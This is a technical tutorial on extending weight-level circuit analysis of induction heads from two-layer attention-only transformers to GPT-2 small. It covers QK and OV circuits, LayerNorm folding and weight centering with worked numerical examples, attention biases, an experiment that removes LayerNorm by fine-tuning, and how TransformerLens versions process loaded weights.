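# From toy transformers to GPT-2 small: carrying over weight-level circuit analysis

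## The two-layer attention-only exercise and what GPT-2 small adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks by recovering the algorithm a network runs from the numbers it has learned, called weights. In weight-level analysis, one way of doing this, the analyst multiplies a model's weight matrices together and works out from the products what the model computes, without running it on chosen text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this method for transformers, the architecture of most current language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They applied it to transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers.

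The best-known finding from two-layer attention-only models is the induction head, a component that lets a model continue a sequence it has already seen. If "Harry Potter" occurred earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". In a two-layer model, the mechanism can be written as a few matrix products, which makes it a convenient teaching exercise. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a natural next model because it also contains induction heads and, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, runs on an ordinary laptop. But the matrix products do not carry over unchanged, because GPT-2 small has parts that the two-layer model lacks or its derivation ignores.

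### Tokens, the residual stream and the two circuits of a head

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The embedding matrix W_E has one row for each entry, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and the model looks up the row for every token in the text. These vectors start the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at each position into logits, one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

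A transformer with no layers would compute only W_E W_U, a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. The row for "Barack" would hold the logits for the token that follows "Barack". Such a model uses only the current token, so at best it can approximate how often one token follows another. Elhage and colleagues call W_E W_U the direct path, and it remains a term in the equations of every larger transformer.

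Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. Vectors are rows throughout what follows, so a product of matrices runs from left to right in the order in which the model applies them. (The original paper uses column vectors, which reverses every product.) Take a destination position with residual vector x_d and a source position, at or before it, with residual vector x_s. The head forms a query x_d W_Q and a key x_s W_K, and their dot product is the attention score:

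score = x_d W_Q W_K^T x_s^T = x_d W_QK x_s^T

The model divides the score by the square root of the head's dimension (8, for heads of 64 dimensions), and a softmax over all allowed sources turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head also computes a value x_s W_V at each source, averages the values by attention weight, and multiplies the result by W_O. A source with attention weight a therefore contributes

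a x_s W_V W_O = a x_s W_OV

to the residual stream at the destination. The four matrices of a head matter only through two products. W_QK = W_Q W_K^T is the QK circuit, which decides where the head attends, and W_OV = W_V W_O is the OV circuit, which decides what the head writes once it attends. If the analyst records the attention weights and then holds them fixed, the rest of an attention-only model is a linear function of its tokens. That is the formal licence for studying the two circuits apart.

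Both products are 768 by 768 in a model of GPT-2 small's width, and their entries mean little by themselves, because the residual stream has no preferred axes. One could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. The remedy is to extend each circuit until it begins and ends at tokens:

- W_E W_QK W_E^T gives the score with which each destination token (row) attends to each source token (column).
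- W_E W_OV W_U gives the effect of each attended source token (row) on the logit of each possible next token (column).

With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each of these tables has about 2.5 billion entries. But everything passes through the head's 64 dimensions, so each table's rank is at most 64. In practice, the analyst keeps the tables in factored form.

The two tables explain nearly all of a one-layer model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues read "skip-trigrams" off them, patterns in which an earlier source token and the current token together raise the probability of a third. They also found that the factoring causes errors. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because the OV circuit's output depends only on the source token. By their summary statistic, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model copied to a significant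 degree, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit.

### The induction circuit, step by step

After the sequence A B … A, the model should predict B. A one-layer head cannot do this in general. To favour B, it would have to attend to B's position, but the key there comes from B's embedding alone, which contains no information about the A before it. At best, the head can have learned that B tends to follow A. In a two-layer model, the first layer can add information about the preceding A at B's position, and a second-layer head can use it to attend there.

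The note comes from a previous-token head, in layer 0 if layers count from zero. This head attends from each position to the one just before, largely regardless of what the tokens are. At B it attends to A and writes A's embedding, transformed by its own OV circuit. With e_A and e_B for the rows of W_E that belong to A and B, and an attention weight close to one, the residual stream at B becomes

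x_B = e_B + e_A W_OV^prev

The added term encodes "the previous token is A". It lies in the directions W_OV^prev writes to, so a later head can distinguish it from "the current token is A".

In layer 1 the induction head runs at the second A. Its query comes from e_A and its key at the earlier B comes from x_B, so the score has two parts:

e_A W_QK^ind x_B^T = e_A W_QK^ind e_B^T + e_A W_QK^ind (W_OV^prev)^T e_A^T

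The first part depends on whether A and B go together in general. The second compares the current token with the token before the source position, and this is the comparison that induction needs. Written for all pairs of tokens at once, it is the K-composition circuit:

W_E W_QK^ind (W_OV^prev)^T W_E^T

Rows stand for the current token and columns for the token before the source. If the theory is right, the largest entry in each row should lie on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

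The remaining step is copying, in which the head attends to B and writes e_B W_OV^ind, which the unembedding turns into logits. The matrix for all tokens is W_E W_OV^ind W_U, and its diagonal should again dominate, so that attending to B raises B's logit.

An idealised, handwritten version makes the middle step more concrete. The residual stream has two halves, one for the current token and one for the previous token, so an embedding has the form (c, 0). W_OV^prev moves the first half into the second, turning (c, 0) into (0, c). W_QK^ind takes the dot product of the destination vector's first half and the source vector's second half, and multiplies it by a constant β. The K-composition circuit then multiplies out to β W_E W_E^T, which is β times the table of dot products between token embeddings. If the embeddings were orthogonal vectors of length one, this table would have β on the diagonal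 and zero elsewhere. The size of β also matters. With one matching source among 100 and zero scores for the rest, a score of 5 after scaling puts about 60% of the attention on the match, while a score of 10 puts 99.5% there. A real head has only 64 dimensions in which to distinguish some 50,000 tokens, so its table is never exactly diagonal.

In K-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head through its keys. It can also enter through the queries (Q-composition, with the matrix W_OV^1 W_QK^2 for an earlier head 1 and a later head 2) or through the values (V-composition, with W_OV^1 W_OV^2). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition doesn't change the attention patterns but combines two movements of information into one. For example, if two heads each attend one token back and the later one reads the earlier one's output, together they carry information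 two tokens forward. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, each the product of the two heads' corresponding matrices.

### What the original two-layer model contained

Elhage and colleagues scored every pair of heads in a trained two-layer model for each kind of composition, using a normalised size of the relevant matrix product. Several heads in layer 1 read the output of one layer 0 head through their keys. That layer 0 head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two positions back. Most other heads took no part in any substantial composition and effectively just added more skip-trigrams.

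The heads in layer 1 behaved as induction heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, an example of ordinary prose. When the current token had not appeared earlier, they attended to a special token at the start of the text and output almost nothing. A harder test used a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, even though the statistics of English are no help with such text.

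Those two tests observe the model as it runs. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tests the weights directly, using the share of a matrix's eigenvalues that are positive to check whether the K-composition circuit matches and the OV circuit copies. A positive eigenvalue of W_E W_OV W_U means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which is a loose form of copying. All the induction heads had a high share of positive eigenvalues in both the matching and the copying matrix. Although these heads were first identified by their K-composition, the paper argues that the sign is new evidence, because a large product need not be positive. It also acknowledges that the statistic is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

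They ruled out V-composition by running the model several times with its attention patterns frozen. Each run fed the heads' saved outputs from the previous run back into the residual stream. This limited how many heads a path could pass through, so the change in loss between runs measured how much paths of each length contributed. Paths through two heads in succession had only a small effect. Because the attention patterns were fixed, the experiment did not test Q- or K-composition.

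The composition diagram was later corrected because a bug in the linear algebra library had made it respond almost only to the induction pattern. The corrected diagram keeps the link to the previous-token head but shows more composition elsewhere, and two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes a similar arrangement in a two-layer attention-only model, where an induction head combines with a head that keeps a rough average of the last four or five tokens. Together they can continue repeated sequences two to five tokens long. So the three-step circuit is the minimal version even among toy models, and trained toy models add to it.

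### The exercise in ARENA and in Hilton's curriculum

ARENA, a programme that teaches the engineering side of AI safety research, turns this analysis into programming exercises on its own two-layer model. *Unit 2*, a syllabus from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, lists the induction-head exercises among its main resources. The syllabus also includes optional material on indirect object identification. In this task, a model has to choose the right name to end a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

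In the exercise described in *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, students first test the model's behaviour by feeding it a random sequence followed by an exact repeat. The loss stays near chance on the first half and drops sharply on the second. Students then use attention patterns to look for the heads responsible. A previous-token head shows up as a bright line one step off the diagonal. An induction head shows up as a stripe in the second half, n − 1 positions back if the repeated block is n tokens long, because the head attends to the token after the current token's earlier copy. These patterns are treated only as clues, and students go on to measure how much each head's output raises the correct logit and how deleting the head changes the predictions.

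Only then do they turn to the weights, with one check for each step of the circuit. For copying, they form W_E W_OV W_U for an induction head and ask how often the largest entry in a row falls on the diagonal, a stricter test than counting positive eigenvalues. They do this for one induction head and then for two together. The second calculation makes sense because two heads that attend to the same source add their outputs, so that the pair acts as a single head with the matrix

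W_E (W_OV^a + W_OV^b) W_U

The sum can have rank 128, while each head alone is limited to 64, so the pair can tell tokens apart better than either head could. A poor score for one head therefore does not refute the copying account, since the model may have divided the vocabulary between two heads. For the previous-token head, students multiply the position vectors through its QK circuit and check that each position prefers the one before it. For the match, they compute the K-composition circuit from the previous section and again look for a dominant diagonal. They then compare composition scores between the two layers with those of random matrices, to test whether the heads identified by their behaviour are also the ones whose weights compose strongly.

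The same course introduces GPT-2 small in an earlier set of exercises, where students write a transformer from scratch and load GPT-2's weights into it. *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, arena-in-12-weeks' unofficial companion to the next notebook, describes the work in that notebook as inspecting activations, testing attention patterns and identifying induction heads with TransformerLens, a software library that exposes a model's internal values. Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum sets its interpretability exercise on GPT-2 directly. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a student who worked through that exercise reports spending around eight hours, most of them on ARENA's material. The student lists two methods for finding the heads, attention patterns and logit attribution, and both involve running the model.

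A student can thus finish the exercise having read the circuit from the weights of the two-layer model but having found the heads in GPT-2 small by watching them run. The student could easily assume that the weight-level account holds for both models. For example, they might expect that rows of W_E are the right inputs for the matching test in GPT-2 small, that high composition scores will identify its circuit, and that all its induction heads copy what they attend to. These expectations are inferred from how the exercise runs, not from student reports.

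### Where the architectures differ

| | Two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2 layers, typically 12 heads of 64 dimensions each | 12 layers, 12 heads of 64 dimensions each |
| MLPs | None | One after each attention layer, with 3,072 neurons |
| LayerNorm | Present in the trained model, left out of the equations | Before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding |
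| Biases | Left out of the equations | On queries, keys, values, attention outputs and both halves of each MLP |
| Embedding and unembedding | Separate symbols, W_E and W_U | Tied: W_U = W_E^T |
| Position | Fixed sinusoidal vectors, added just before W_Q and W_K | Learned vectors, added to the token embeddings at the start |

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the other standard kind of transformer layer. It multiplies the residual vector at each position separately by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting neuron, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back.

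Before a layer reads a residual vector, LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The table shows that the original toy models had LayerNorm too, so it is not new in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues left it out of their equations because everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division scales each path's contribution without changing its direction, but the scale varies with the input. They note that, as a result, the sizes of paths through different layers are no longer easy to compare.

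"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" omits biases on the basis of a similar argument. A bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra dimension that always equals one, and in an attention-only model most biases end up as constant additions to the logits. Query biases are an exception, and they matter when interpreting attention. If a head adds b_Q to every query, its score gains the term b_Q W_K^T x_s^T, which depends on the source but is the same for every destination. The head will then favour certain source tokens whatever the current token is, and this preference cannot be seen from W_QK alone.

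GPT-2 small ties its embeddings (W_U = W_E^T), so the direct path can't represent bigram statistics on its own. Leaving the final LayerNorm aside, the product W_E W_U becomes W_E W_E^T, which is symmetric. It gives "Obama" after "Barack" exactly the same logit as "Barack" after "Obama", and it tends to give every token a high logit for following itself. Some other part of the model has to break this symmetry before the model can predict even which token usually follows the current one.

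Both models use position vectors, but they add them in different places. The toy model adds them only to the inputs for queries and keys. Its values come from the residual stream without them, so heads can't copy position vectors, and a previous-token head copies only content. GPT-2 small adds its position vectors to the residual stream at the start. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* follows the same GPT layout in a short program whose first line sums a token table and a position table, and whose last line multiplies by the transposed token table. In these models, the value at token A's position contains information about both the token and its position, and an OV circuit can move either.

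That allows a second way to build an induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. At the second A, a head in an early layer attends to the first A and copies its position vector. A later head uses this vector in its query, shifted by one place, to attend to the position right after the first A, where B is. This circuit uses no previous-token head, and its heads compose through queries instead of keys. The toy models cannot learn it, so people won't find it in an exercise based on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists finding induction heads that work this way in GPT-2 small as an unsolved exercise.

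### Why one cannot simply expand every path

In the toy model, the analyst can in principle write out every path from input token to logits. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream or passes through one of 12 heads. That gives 13 options per layer and 13^2 = 169 paths over two layers: the direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer. Each path is a product of matrices that begins with W_E and ends with W_U. With the attention patterns held fixed, the paths sum exactly to the logits, LayerNorm and biases aside. V-composition turned out to matter little in the original model, so the analyst could drop the 144 two-head paths, leaving 25.

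The attention layers of GPT-2 small alone allow 13^12 paths, or about 2.3 × 10^13. Examining a million of them per second would take roughly nine months, and each path is a table of 2.5 billion entries. About three-quarters of the paths run through eleven or twelve heads, while only 144 run through one head and 9,504 through two. Attention scores involve even more terms, because they depend on the paths to both the query and the key. For a head in the last layer, there are 13^11 paths to each, which gives around 3 × 10^24 pairs. Most of these terms may well be negligible, but an analyst has to determine which ones from the weights.

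The MLPs are a different kind of obstacle, one that more computing power would not remove. Path expansion works because a linear map applied to a sum equals the sum of the map applied to each part. GELU, the non-linear function in GPT-2's neurons, does not have this property. Suppose one path delivers +1 to a neuron and another delivers −1. The neuron receives 0 and outputs 0, but the two inputs taken separately would give about 0.84 and −0.16, which add up to 0.68. There is therefore no unique way to divide the neuron's output among the paths that fed it, and the expansion stops at the first MLP it meets. The analyst can still treat the MLP's output as a new starting point and expand onward from there.

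Attention-only models leave out MLPs, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that less than the remaining third can be understood without MLPs, because many attention heads exchange information with them. They nonetheless found some circuits in large models that consist only of attention heads and embeddings. They also reported that large models form many induction heads, whose basic building block is still K-composition with a previous-token head.

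## Folding LayerNorm into the weights and centering them

In the toy equations, a head multiplies the residual stream by W_Q, W_K and W_V directly. In GPT-2 small, a LayerNorm comes first. The model has 25 LayerNorms (two per layer and one before the unembedding), each with its own gain and bias of 768 numbers. An analyst who multiplies the stored matrices together ignores all of these LayerNorms. Folding avoids most of that error by moving everything except the division by the standard deviation into the neighbouring weights.

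The LayerNorm gains in GPT-2 small differ enough between dimensions for folding to matter. The position vectors are active in a distinct cluster of dimensions and close to zero elsewhere, and the gains in layer 0 scale that cluster down. Later gains mostly pick out a few dimensions, including dimension 138, which the gains before many of the MLPs amplify. A token's value in that dimension seems to track how common the token is. This scaling is not visible in W_Q, W_K or the MLPs' own matrices.

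### Moving the gain and bias into the next layer

Write x for a residual vector with n entries (768 in GPT-2 small). In this notation, LayerNorm's four steps are:

1. It subtracts the mean of the entries: x_1 = x C, where C = I − J/n and J is the n by n matrix of ones.
2. It divides by the standard deviation: x_2 = x_1 / σ, where σ is the root mean square of the entries of x_1. (A tiny constant inside the root prevents division by zero.)
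3. It multiplies each entry by its gain: x_3 = x_2 diag(gain).
4. It adds the bias: x_4 = x_3 + bias.

The centering matrix C removes the part of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and keeps the other 767 dimensions. Applying it a second time has no effect, so C C = C. Dividing the centered vector by σ then rescales it to length √768, about 27.7.

A linear layer with weights W and bias b follows. Its output is

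y = x_4 W + b = (1/σ) x C diag(gain) W + bias W + b

Everything except x and σ is now a fixed number, so the analyst can collect the fixed parts into new weights and a new bias:

W' = C diag(gain) W

b' = b + bias W

The layer's output is then x W' / σ + b'. Centering the reading weights just means multiplying diag(gain) W by C from the left, which subtracts each column's mean from that column.

We can check this by hand with x = (4, 1, 1), gain (1, 2, 1), LayerNorm bias (0, 1, 0), and a layer with a single output, reading weights (1, 1, 1) and no bias of its own. The mean of x is 2, so step 1 gives (2, −1, −1). The mean of the squares of these entries is also 2, so σ is 1.414 and step 2 gives (1.414, −0.707, −0.707). Multiplying by the gain gives (1.414, −1.414, −0.707), and adding the LayerNorm bias gives (1.414, −0.414, −0.707). The reading weights add these entries up to 0.293.

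To fold the weights, we first multiply the reading weights by the gain, which gives (1, 2, 1). Their mean is 4/3, and subtracting it leaves (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The folded bias is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. The product of x with the folded weights is −4/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = −1. Dividing by 1.414 gives −0.707, and adding the bias gives 0.293 again.

The folded weights show that the layer compares the second entry of x with the average of the other two. This is hard to see from the original weights, (1, 1, 1), which suggest that the layer adds up its inputs. LayerNorm has already made those inputs sum to zero, so without the gain and the bias the output would be zero for every x. The folded weights also show which changes to x leave the output the same. Adding 10 to every entry leaves the product at −1, and doubling x doubles both the product and σ, so the output is 0.293 in both cases.

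In an attention layer, one LayerNorm feeds the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads, so its gain and bias go into 36 matrices and their biases. The gain enters the QK circuit twice:

W'_QK = C diag(gain) W_QK diag(gain) C

Folding therefore multiplies the entry linking destination dimension i to source dimension j by gain_i × gain_j before centering. If a dimension has a gain of 0.5, the entry linking it to itself shrinks to a quarter of its original value. In the OV circuit, the gain applies once, on the input side: W'_OV = C diag(gain) W_V W_O.

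Folding also restores the rotational symmetry that the toy analysis relied on. The gain acts on individual coordinates, so in the stored model one can't rotate the residual stream and the matrices that read from or write to it without changing the output. Once the gain is part of those matrices and every vector in the stream has mean zero, LayerNorm only divides by a length, which rotation does not change.

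The final LayerNorm is a special case because GPT-2's unembedding is the transposed embedding table. After folding, the unembedding becomes C diag(gain) W_E^T, which is no longer the transpose of W_E. It also gains a bias, bias W_E^T, that the stored model does not have and that raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount in every context. The final LayerNorm also changes the direct path W_E W_E^T, which is symmetric without it. The gain alone would preserve the symmetry, but subtracting the mean adds a rank-one matrix, the bias adds a constant for each candidate token, and σ divides each row by a number. "Obama" after "Barack" and "Barack" after "Obama" can therefore get different logits, but these corrections are far too simple to encode which token follows which.

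### Centering what the layers write

The same matrix C can also multiply the weights that write to the residual stream: the token and position embeddings, and the output matrix and bias of each attention layer and MLP. Here C multiplies on the right (W becomes W C), which subtracts the mean from each vector that the weights write.

This changes nothing downstream. The residual stream is a sum of writes, so centering each write centers the sum. Every component that reads the stream in GPT-2 first centers its input, and since C C = C, it gets the same vector as before. The standard deviation is also the same, because LayerNorm computes it after subtracting the mean. Suppose the vector (4, 1, 1) from the example is the sum of an embedding (3, 1, −1) and a head's output (1, 0, 2). Centering them gives (2, 0, −2) and (0, −1, 1), which add up to (2, −1, −1), the same vector that step 1 produced.

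The argument holds only if every component that reads the residual stream subtracts the mean. Many newer language models use RMSNorm, a variant that only divides by the root mean square and multiplies by a gain. In these models, the all-ones direction carries information, and removing it changes the output. TransformerLens' documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* therefore specifies turning off both the centering and bias steps when folding RMSNorm.

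Centering removes the mean over the 768 entries of a single vector, which is easy to confuse with the average embedding over all 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 small's average embedding is large, and neither LayerNorm nor centering the weights removes it, apart from its component along (1, 1, …, 1). Every destination token's embedding includes this average vector, m, so every score in the table W_E W_QK W_E^T includes the term m W_QK e_s^T, where e_s is the source token's embedding. This term favours the same source tokens for every destination, so a table can show strong columns that have little to do with matching particular pairs of tokens.

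Centering the unembedding subtracts from each row of W_U its mean over the vocabulary, where each token has one column. At any one position, this lowers every logit by the same amount c. The probabilities don't change, because the factor exp(−c) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. For example, the logits (3, 1, 2) become (1, −1, 0), and both give the probabilities 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245.

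Centering does change the logits, so it also changes any measurement of a single logit. A head that adds 5 to every logit has no effect on the prediction, but before centering it seems to support the right answer strongly. After centering, its contribution is zero. The toy exercise's copying test counts how often the largest entry in a row of W_E W_OV W_U lies on the diagonal. Centering doesn't affect this count, because it subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, but it can flip the sign of a diagonal entry and change the eigenvalues. A statement such as "attending to this token raises its logit" has a clear meaning only relative to other tokens, and each entry in the centered matrix is measured relative to the mean of its row.

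Centering also affects measures that depend on a matrix's norm. An uncentered reading matrix can have a large component along (1, 1, …, 1) that never affects the output but still counts towards the norm. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that composition scores change substantially under this kind of preprocessing. It also notes that the two-layer attention-only model available in TransformerLens has LayerNorm before its layers and before its unembedding, so a class can practise folding on this toy model before moving to GPT-2.

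### Which attention biases matter

Folding changes a head's query, key and value biases but doesn't remove them. It adds LayerNorm's bias, multiplied by the matching weight matrix, to each one. The query bias, for example, becomes b_Q + bias W_Q, so a head with b_Q = 0 in the stored weights can still have a query bias after folding.

The value bias is the easiest to deal with. With attention weights a_s over the sources s and normalised inputs x_s, a head writes

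Σ a_s (x_s W_V + b_V) W_O = Σ a_s x_s W_V W_O + b_V W_O

The last term has no attention weight because the weights sum to one. It is the same vector at every position in every text, wherever the head attends. The analyst can therefore set b_V to zero and add the constant to the attention layer's output bias, summing over its heads:

b_O' = b_O + Σ_h b_V^h W_O^h

After this step, the OV circuit accounts for all of a head's output, which depends entirely on what the head attends to. The step doesn't change GPT-2 small's predictions, but it can change the results of ablating a head. Setting a head's averaged value vector to zero also removes b_V W_O in the stored model, whereas in the processed model that constant remains in b_O'.

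For the queries and keys, multiplying out the score gives four terms:

(x_d W_Q + b_Q)(x_s W_K + b_K)^T = x_d W_QK x_s^T + b_Q W_K^T x_s^T + x_d W_Q b_K^T + b_Q b_K^T

The softmax normalizes the scores across all sources for each destination. Both terms with b_K are the same for every source, so they shift all the scores equally and cancel. An analyst could therefore set every head's key bias to zero without changing any attention pattern. The term with only the query bias, b_Q W_K^T x_s^T, differs between sources and does not cancel.

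Suppose that, after the usual division by 8, a head's QK circuit gives two sources the scores 2 and 1. The softmax then puts 73% of the attention on the first source and 27% on the second. If the query bias adds 0 to the first score and 3 to the second, the scores become 2 and 4, and the split becomes 12% to 88%. A key-bias term of 5 would raise both scores equally, to 7 and 9, so the split would not change.

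In a table of QK scores, the query-bias term adds the same list of numbers to every row, so leaving it out can change which entry in a row is largest. The K-composition circuit needs a similar correction, b_Q W_K^T (W_OV^prev)^T W_E^T, which raises the scores of positions that follow certain tokens, whatever the current token is.

### What folding cannot remove

The division by σ remains. Writing σ_d for the destination and σ_s for the source, and using folded weights throughout, the score before the division by 8 is

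(1 / (σ_d σ_s)) x_d W'_QK x_s^T + (1 / σ_s) b'_Q W'_K^T x_s^T + terms equal for all sources

At the destination, σ_d acts like a temperature, a number that divides all the scores before a softmax and so makes the result flatter or sharper. If the matching term alone gives two sources scores of 6 and 8, they receive 12% and 88% of the attention. Doubling σ_d changes the scores to 3 and 4 and the split to 27% and 73%, but keeps the sources in the same order. σ_d divides only the matching term, not the query-bias term, so a larger σ_d also gives the head's fixed preferences more influence relative to the match.

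The scale at the keys can change the order of the source tokens. If σ_s is 1 at the first source and 2 at the second, the same scores of 6 and 8 become 6 and 4, and the first source now ranks higher. A table of QK scores therefore ranks source tokens correctly only if their residual vectors have similar standard deviations or if the analyst divides each score by the actual standard deviation.

In layer 0, an analyst can include LayerNorm's σ without running the model on any text. The residual vector there is the sum of one of 50,257 token vectors and one of 1,024 position vectors, so σ has about 51 million possible values, all computable from the embedding tables. From layer 1 onward, σ also depends on the outputs of earlier layers, which depend on the text.

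For the values, LayerNorm divides each source's contribution to the head's output by that source's σ_s, which changes the contribution's size but not its direction. The entries within a row of the copying table therefore keep their order, but we can no longer compare the contributions of two sources from the weights alone. The final LayerNorm divides the sum of all the components' writes at a position by a single number, so it doesn't alter their relative contributions to a logit.

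For this reason, analysts often record σ from one run and treat it as a constant. With σ fixed, the logits again split exactly into contributions from the components. This split describes that run, but it predicts the effect of removing a component less well, because the removal changes σ. Suppose the stream consists of two centered, perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Removing the shorter part reduces the total length to 4, which makes the longer part a quarter larger after LayerNorm than it was before the removal, even though that part itself has not changed. This is one way a model can seem to repair itself after an ablation. Removing a component that contributes little to the total length barely changes σ, so treating σ as a constant is safest for small parts of the stream and least safe for a circuit that accounts for much of its length.

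The approximation also fails at the first position in the text. That position can attend only to itself, so its residual vector depends only on the token there. In GPT-2 small, this vector has a much larger norm than those at other positions, and tokens that mark the end of a text tend to have large norms too. A single average σ would fit neither the first position nor the others. Dividing by the large σ at the first position makes a write of ordinary size nearly disappear. This could well matter for induction heads, which in the toy model attended to a special token at the start of the text when they found no match. If GPT-2's heads do something similar, their fallback score comes from a position where σ is far from typical.

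None of this shows whether GPT-2 uses LayerNorm's division to compute something or has only learned to work despite it. Using it for computation is possible in principle, since a network whose only non-linear operation is LayerNorm can solve classification problems that no linear model can.

### Taking LayerNorm out by fine-tuning

Removing the division is one way to find out how much it matters. In 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, released a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm. They replaced σ with a fixed average in one LayerNorm at a time, and after each replacement trained the model a little further on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. With σ fixed, LayerNorm is entirely linear, and the rest of it folds into the weights.

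Each replacement raised the loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, from about 3.0 to 3.5 and sometimes to around 5. Between 10 and 100 training steps usually brought it back to 3.0–3.1. If too much changed at once, the loss rose to about 8 and rarely recovered. An increase of 0.1 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 10%, so the remaining damage was small. The whole procedure took about an hour of training on roughly 500 million tokens.

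The order of removal affected the result. The recipe that worked removed the LayerNorms before the MLPs first, then those for queries and keys, then those for values, and finally the one before the unembedding. Starting with the final LayerNorm caused a much larger jump in loss, and in one such run the loss was still 3.138 after 400 further steps. Among the attention inputs, the values were the hardest. Removing their LayerNorm worked only when end-of-text tokens initially got the same large average σ as the first position. Queries and keys caused less trouble, although their scale determines how sharp attention is and how it weights sources.

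The finished model performed nearly as well as ordinary GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, on The Pile (another large text collection) and on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion. It fell further behind on The Pile than on the text it had trained on. This might mean it generalises slightly worse, or it might be chance.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends the removal to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with about 1.5 billion parameters. The results are limited to inference because both experiments start from models that had LayerNorm throughout their original training, where it keeps learning stable. Neither experiment shows how to train a large model without it.

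It follows from the equations that removing LayerNorm helps attribution methods. Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by the unembedding to find how much it adds to a logit. In ordinary GPT-2, this requires a recorded σ, and the result changes if another component is missing. Without LayerNorm, the logits are a plain sum of the components' contributions and a constant, so a head's direct contribution is exact and does not depend on what the other components write. Paths through different layers can also be compared in size, which Elhage and colleagues had noted was difficult with LayerNorm. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one internal value with another, gains less. It treats the model as linear around its current state, and removing LayerNorm eliminates only one non-linear operation. The attention softmax and the MLPs'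 GELU remain.

The experiments show that a model very close to GPT-2 in weights and performance can work without a scale that varies with the input. They don't show that the original model ignores this scale, and the jumps in loss suggest that it doesn't, because replacing the scale with an average hurt performance until the other weights adapted. The adaptation also removed the first position's unusual norm. In its write-up, Apollo expects the two models' internal mechanisms to be similar in many ways but not identical, and recommends the model without LayerNorm as more convenient to study. A circuit found in that model is a good hypothesis about GPT-2 small, to be tested on the original weights.

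### Which weights TransformerLens loads

Whether a student's matrices are already folded depends on how the software loaded them. For years, most exercises used HookedTransformer, the main model class of TransformerLens. Its loading function folded LayerNorm and centered the writing weights and the unembedding by default, so many students have worked with processed weights without seeing the processing.

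Version 3.0, released in April 2026, changed this. The recommended way to load a model is now TransformerBridge, which wraps the Hugging Face implementation and leaves its weights unchanged (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The same code for multiplying W_Q by W_K^T can therefore return different matrices depending on the loader. According to the TransformerLens README, the bridge's logits and activations match those of Hugging Face, not those of HookedTransformer.

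To get the old weights back, the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, this folds LayerNorm, centers the writing weights and the unembedding, and folds the value biases by default. Each step has its own switch, and `no_processing=True` turns them all off while keeping the rest of the compatibility layer. Another step, off by default, factors W_QK and W_OV into tidier matrices without changing the circuits.

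HookedTransformer is deprecated but still works in the 3.x versions. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it, though in the April announcement Larson described the removal as intended but not yet official. Course material that imports HookedTransformer should therefore specify a 3.x version. The installed version also matters for code that uses the bridge, because the installation instructions for Python 3.8 and 3.9 select TransformerLens 2, which has no bridge.

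Since version numbers and copied notebooks can mislead, a class does better to test the weights themselves. Each processing step leaves a mark that takes one line of code to check:

| Step | What to compute | Stored GPT-2 weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm, with centering | Mean of each column of W_Q, over the 768 input dimensions | Not zero in general | Zero |
| Centering the writing weights | Mean of each token's embedding, over its 768 entries | Not zero in general | Zero |
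| Centering the unembedding | Mean of each row of W_U, over the vocabulary | Not zero in general | Zero |
| Folding the value biases | b_V of every head | Not zero in general | Zero |
| Any change to the unembedding | W_U − W_E^T | Zero | Not zero |

"Zero" means zero up to rounding error. A second check compares the outputs of the two versions on the same text. Their next-token probabilities should agree, while their logits at each position should differ by a single constant. If the probabilities disagree, the processing went wrong. If the logits also agree, the two versions probably have the same unembedding.

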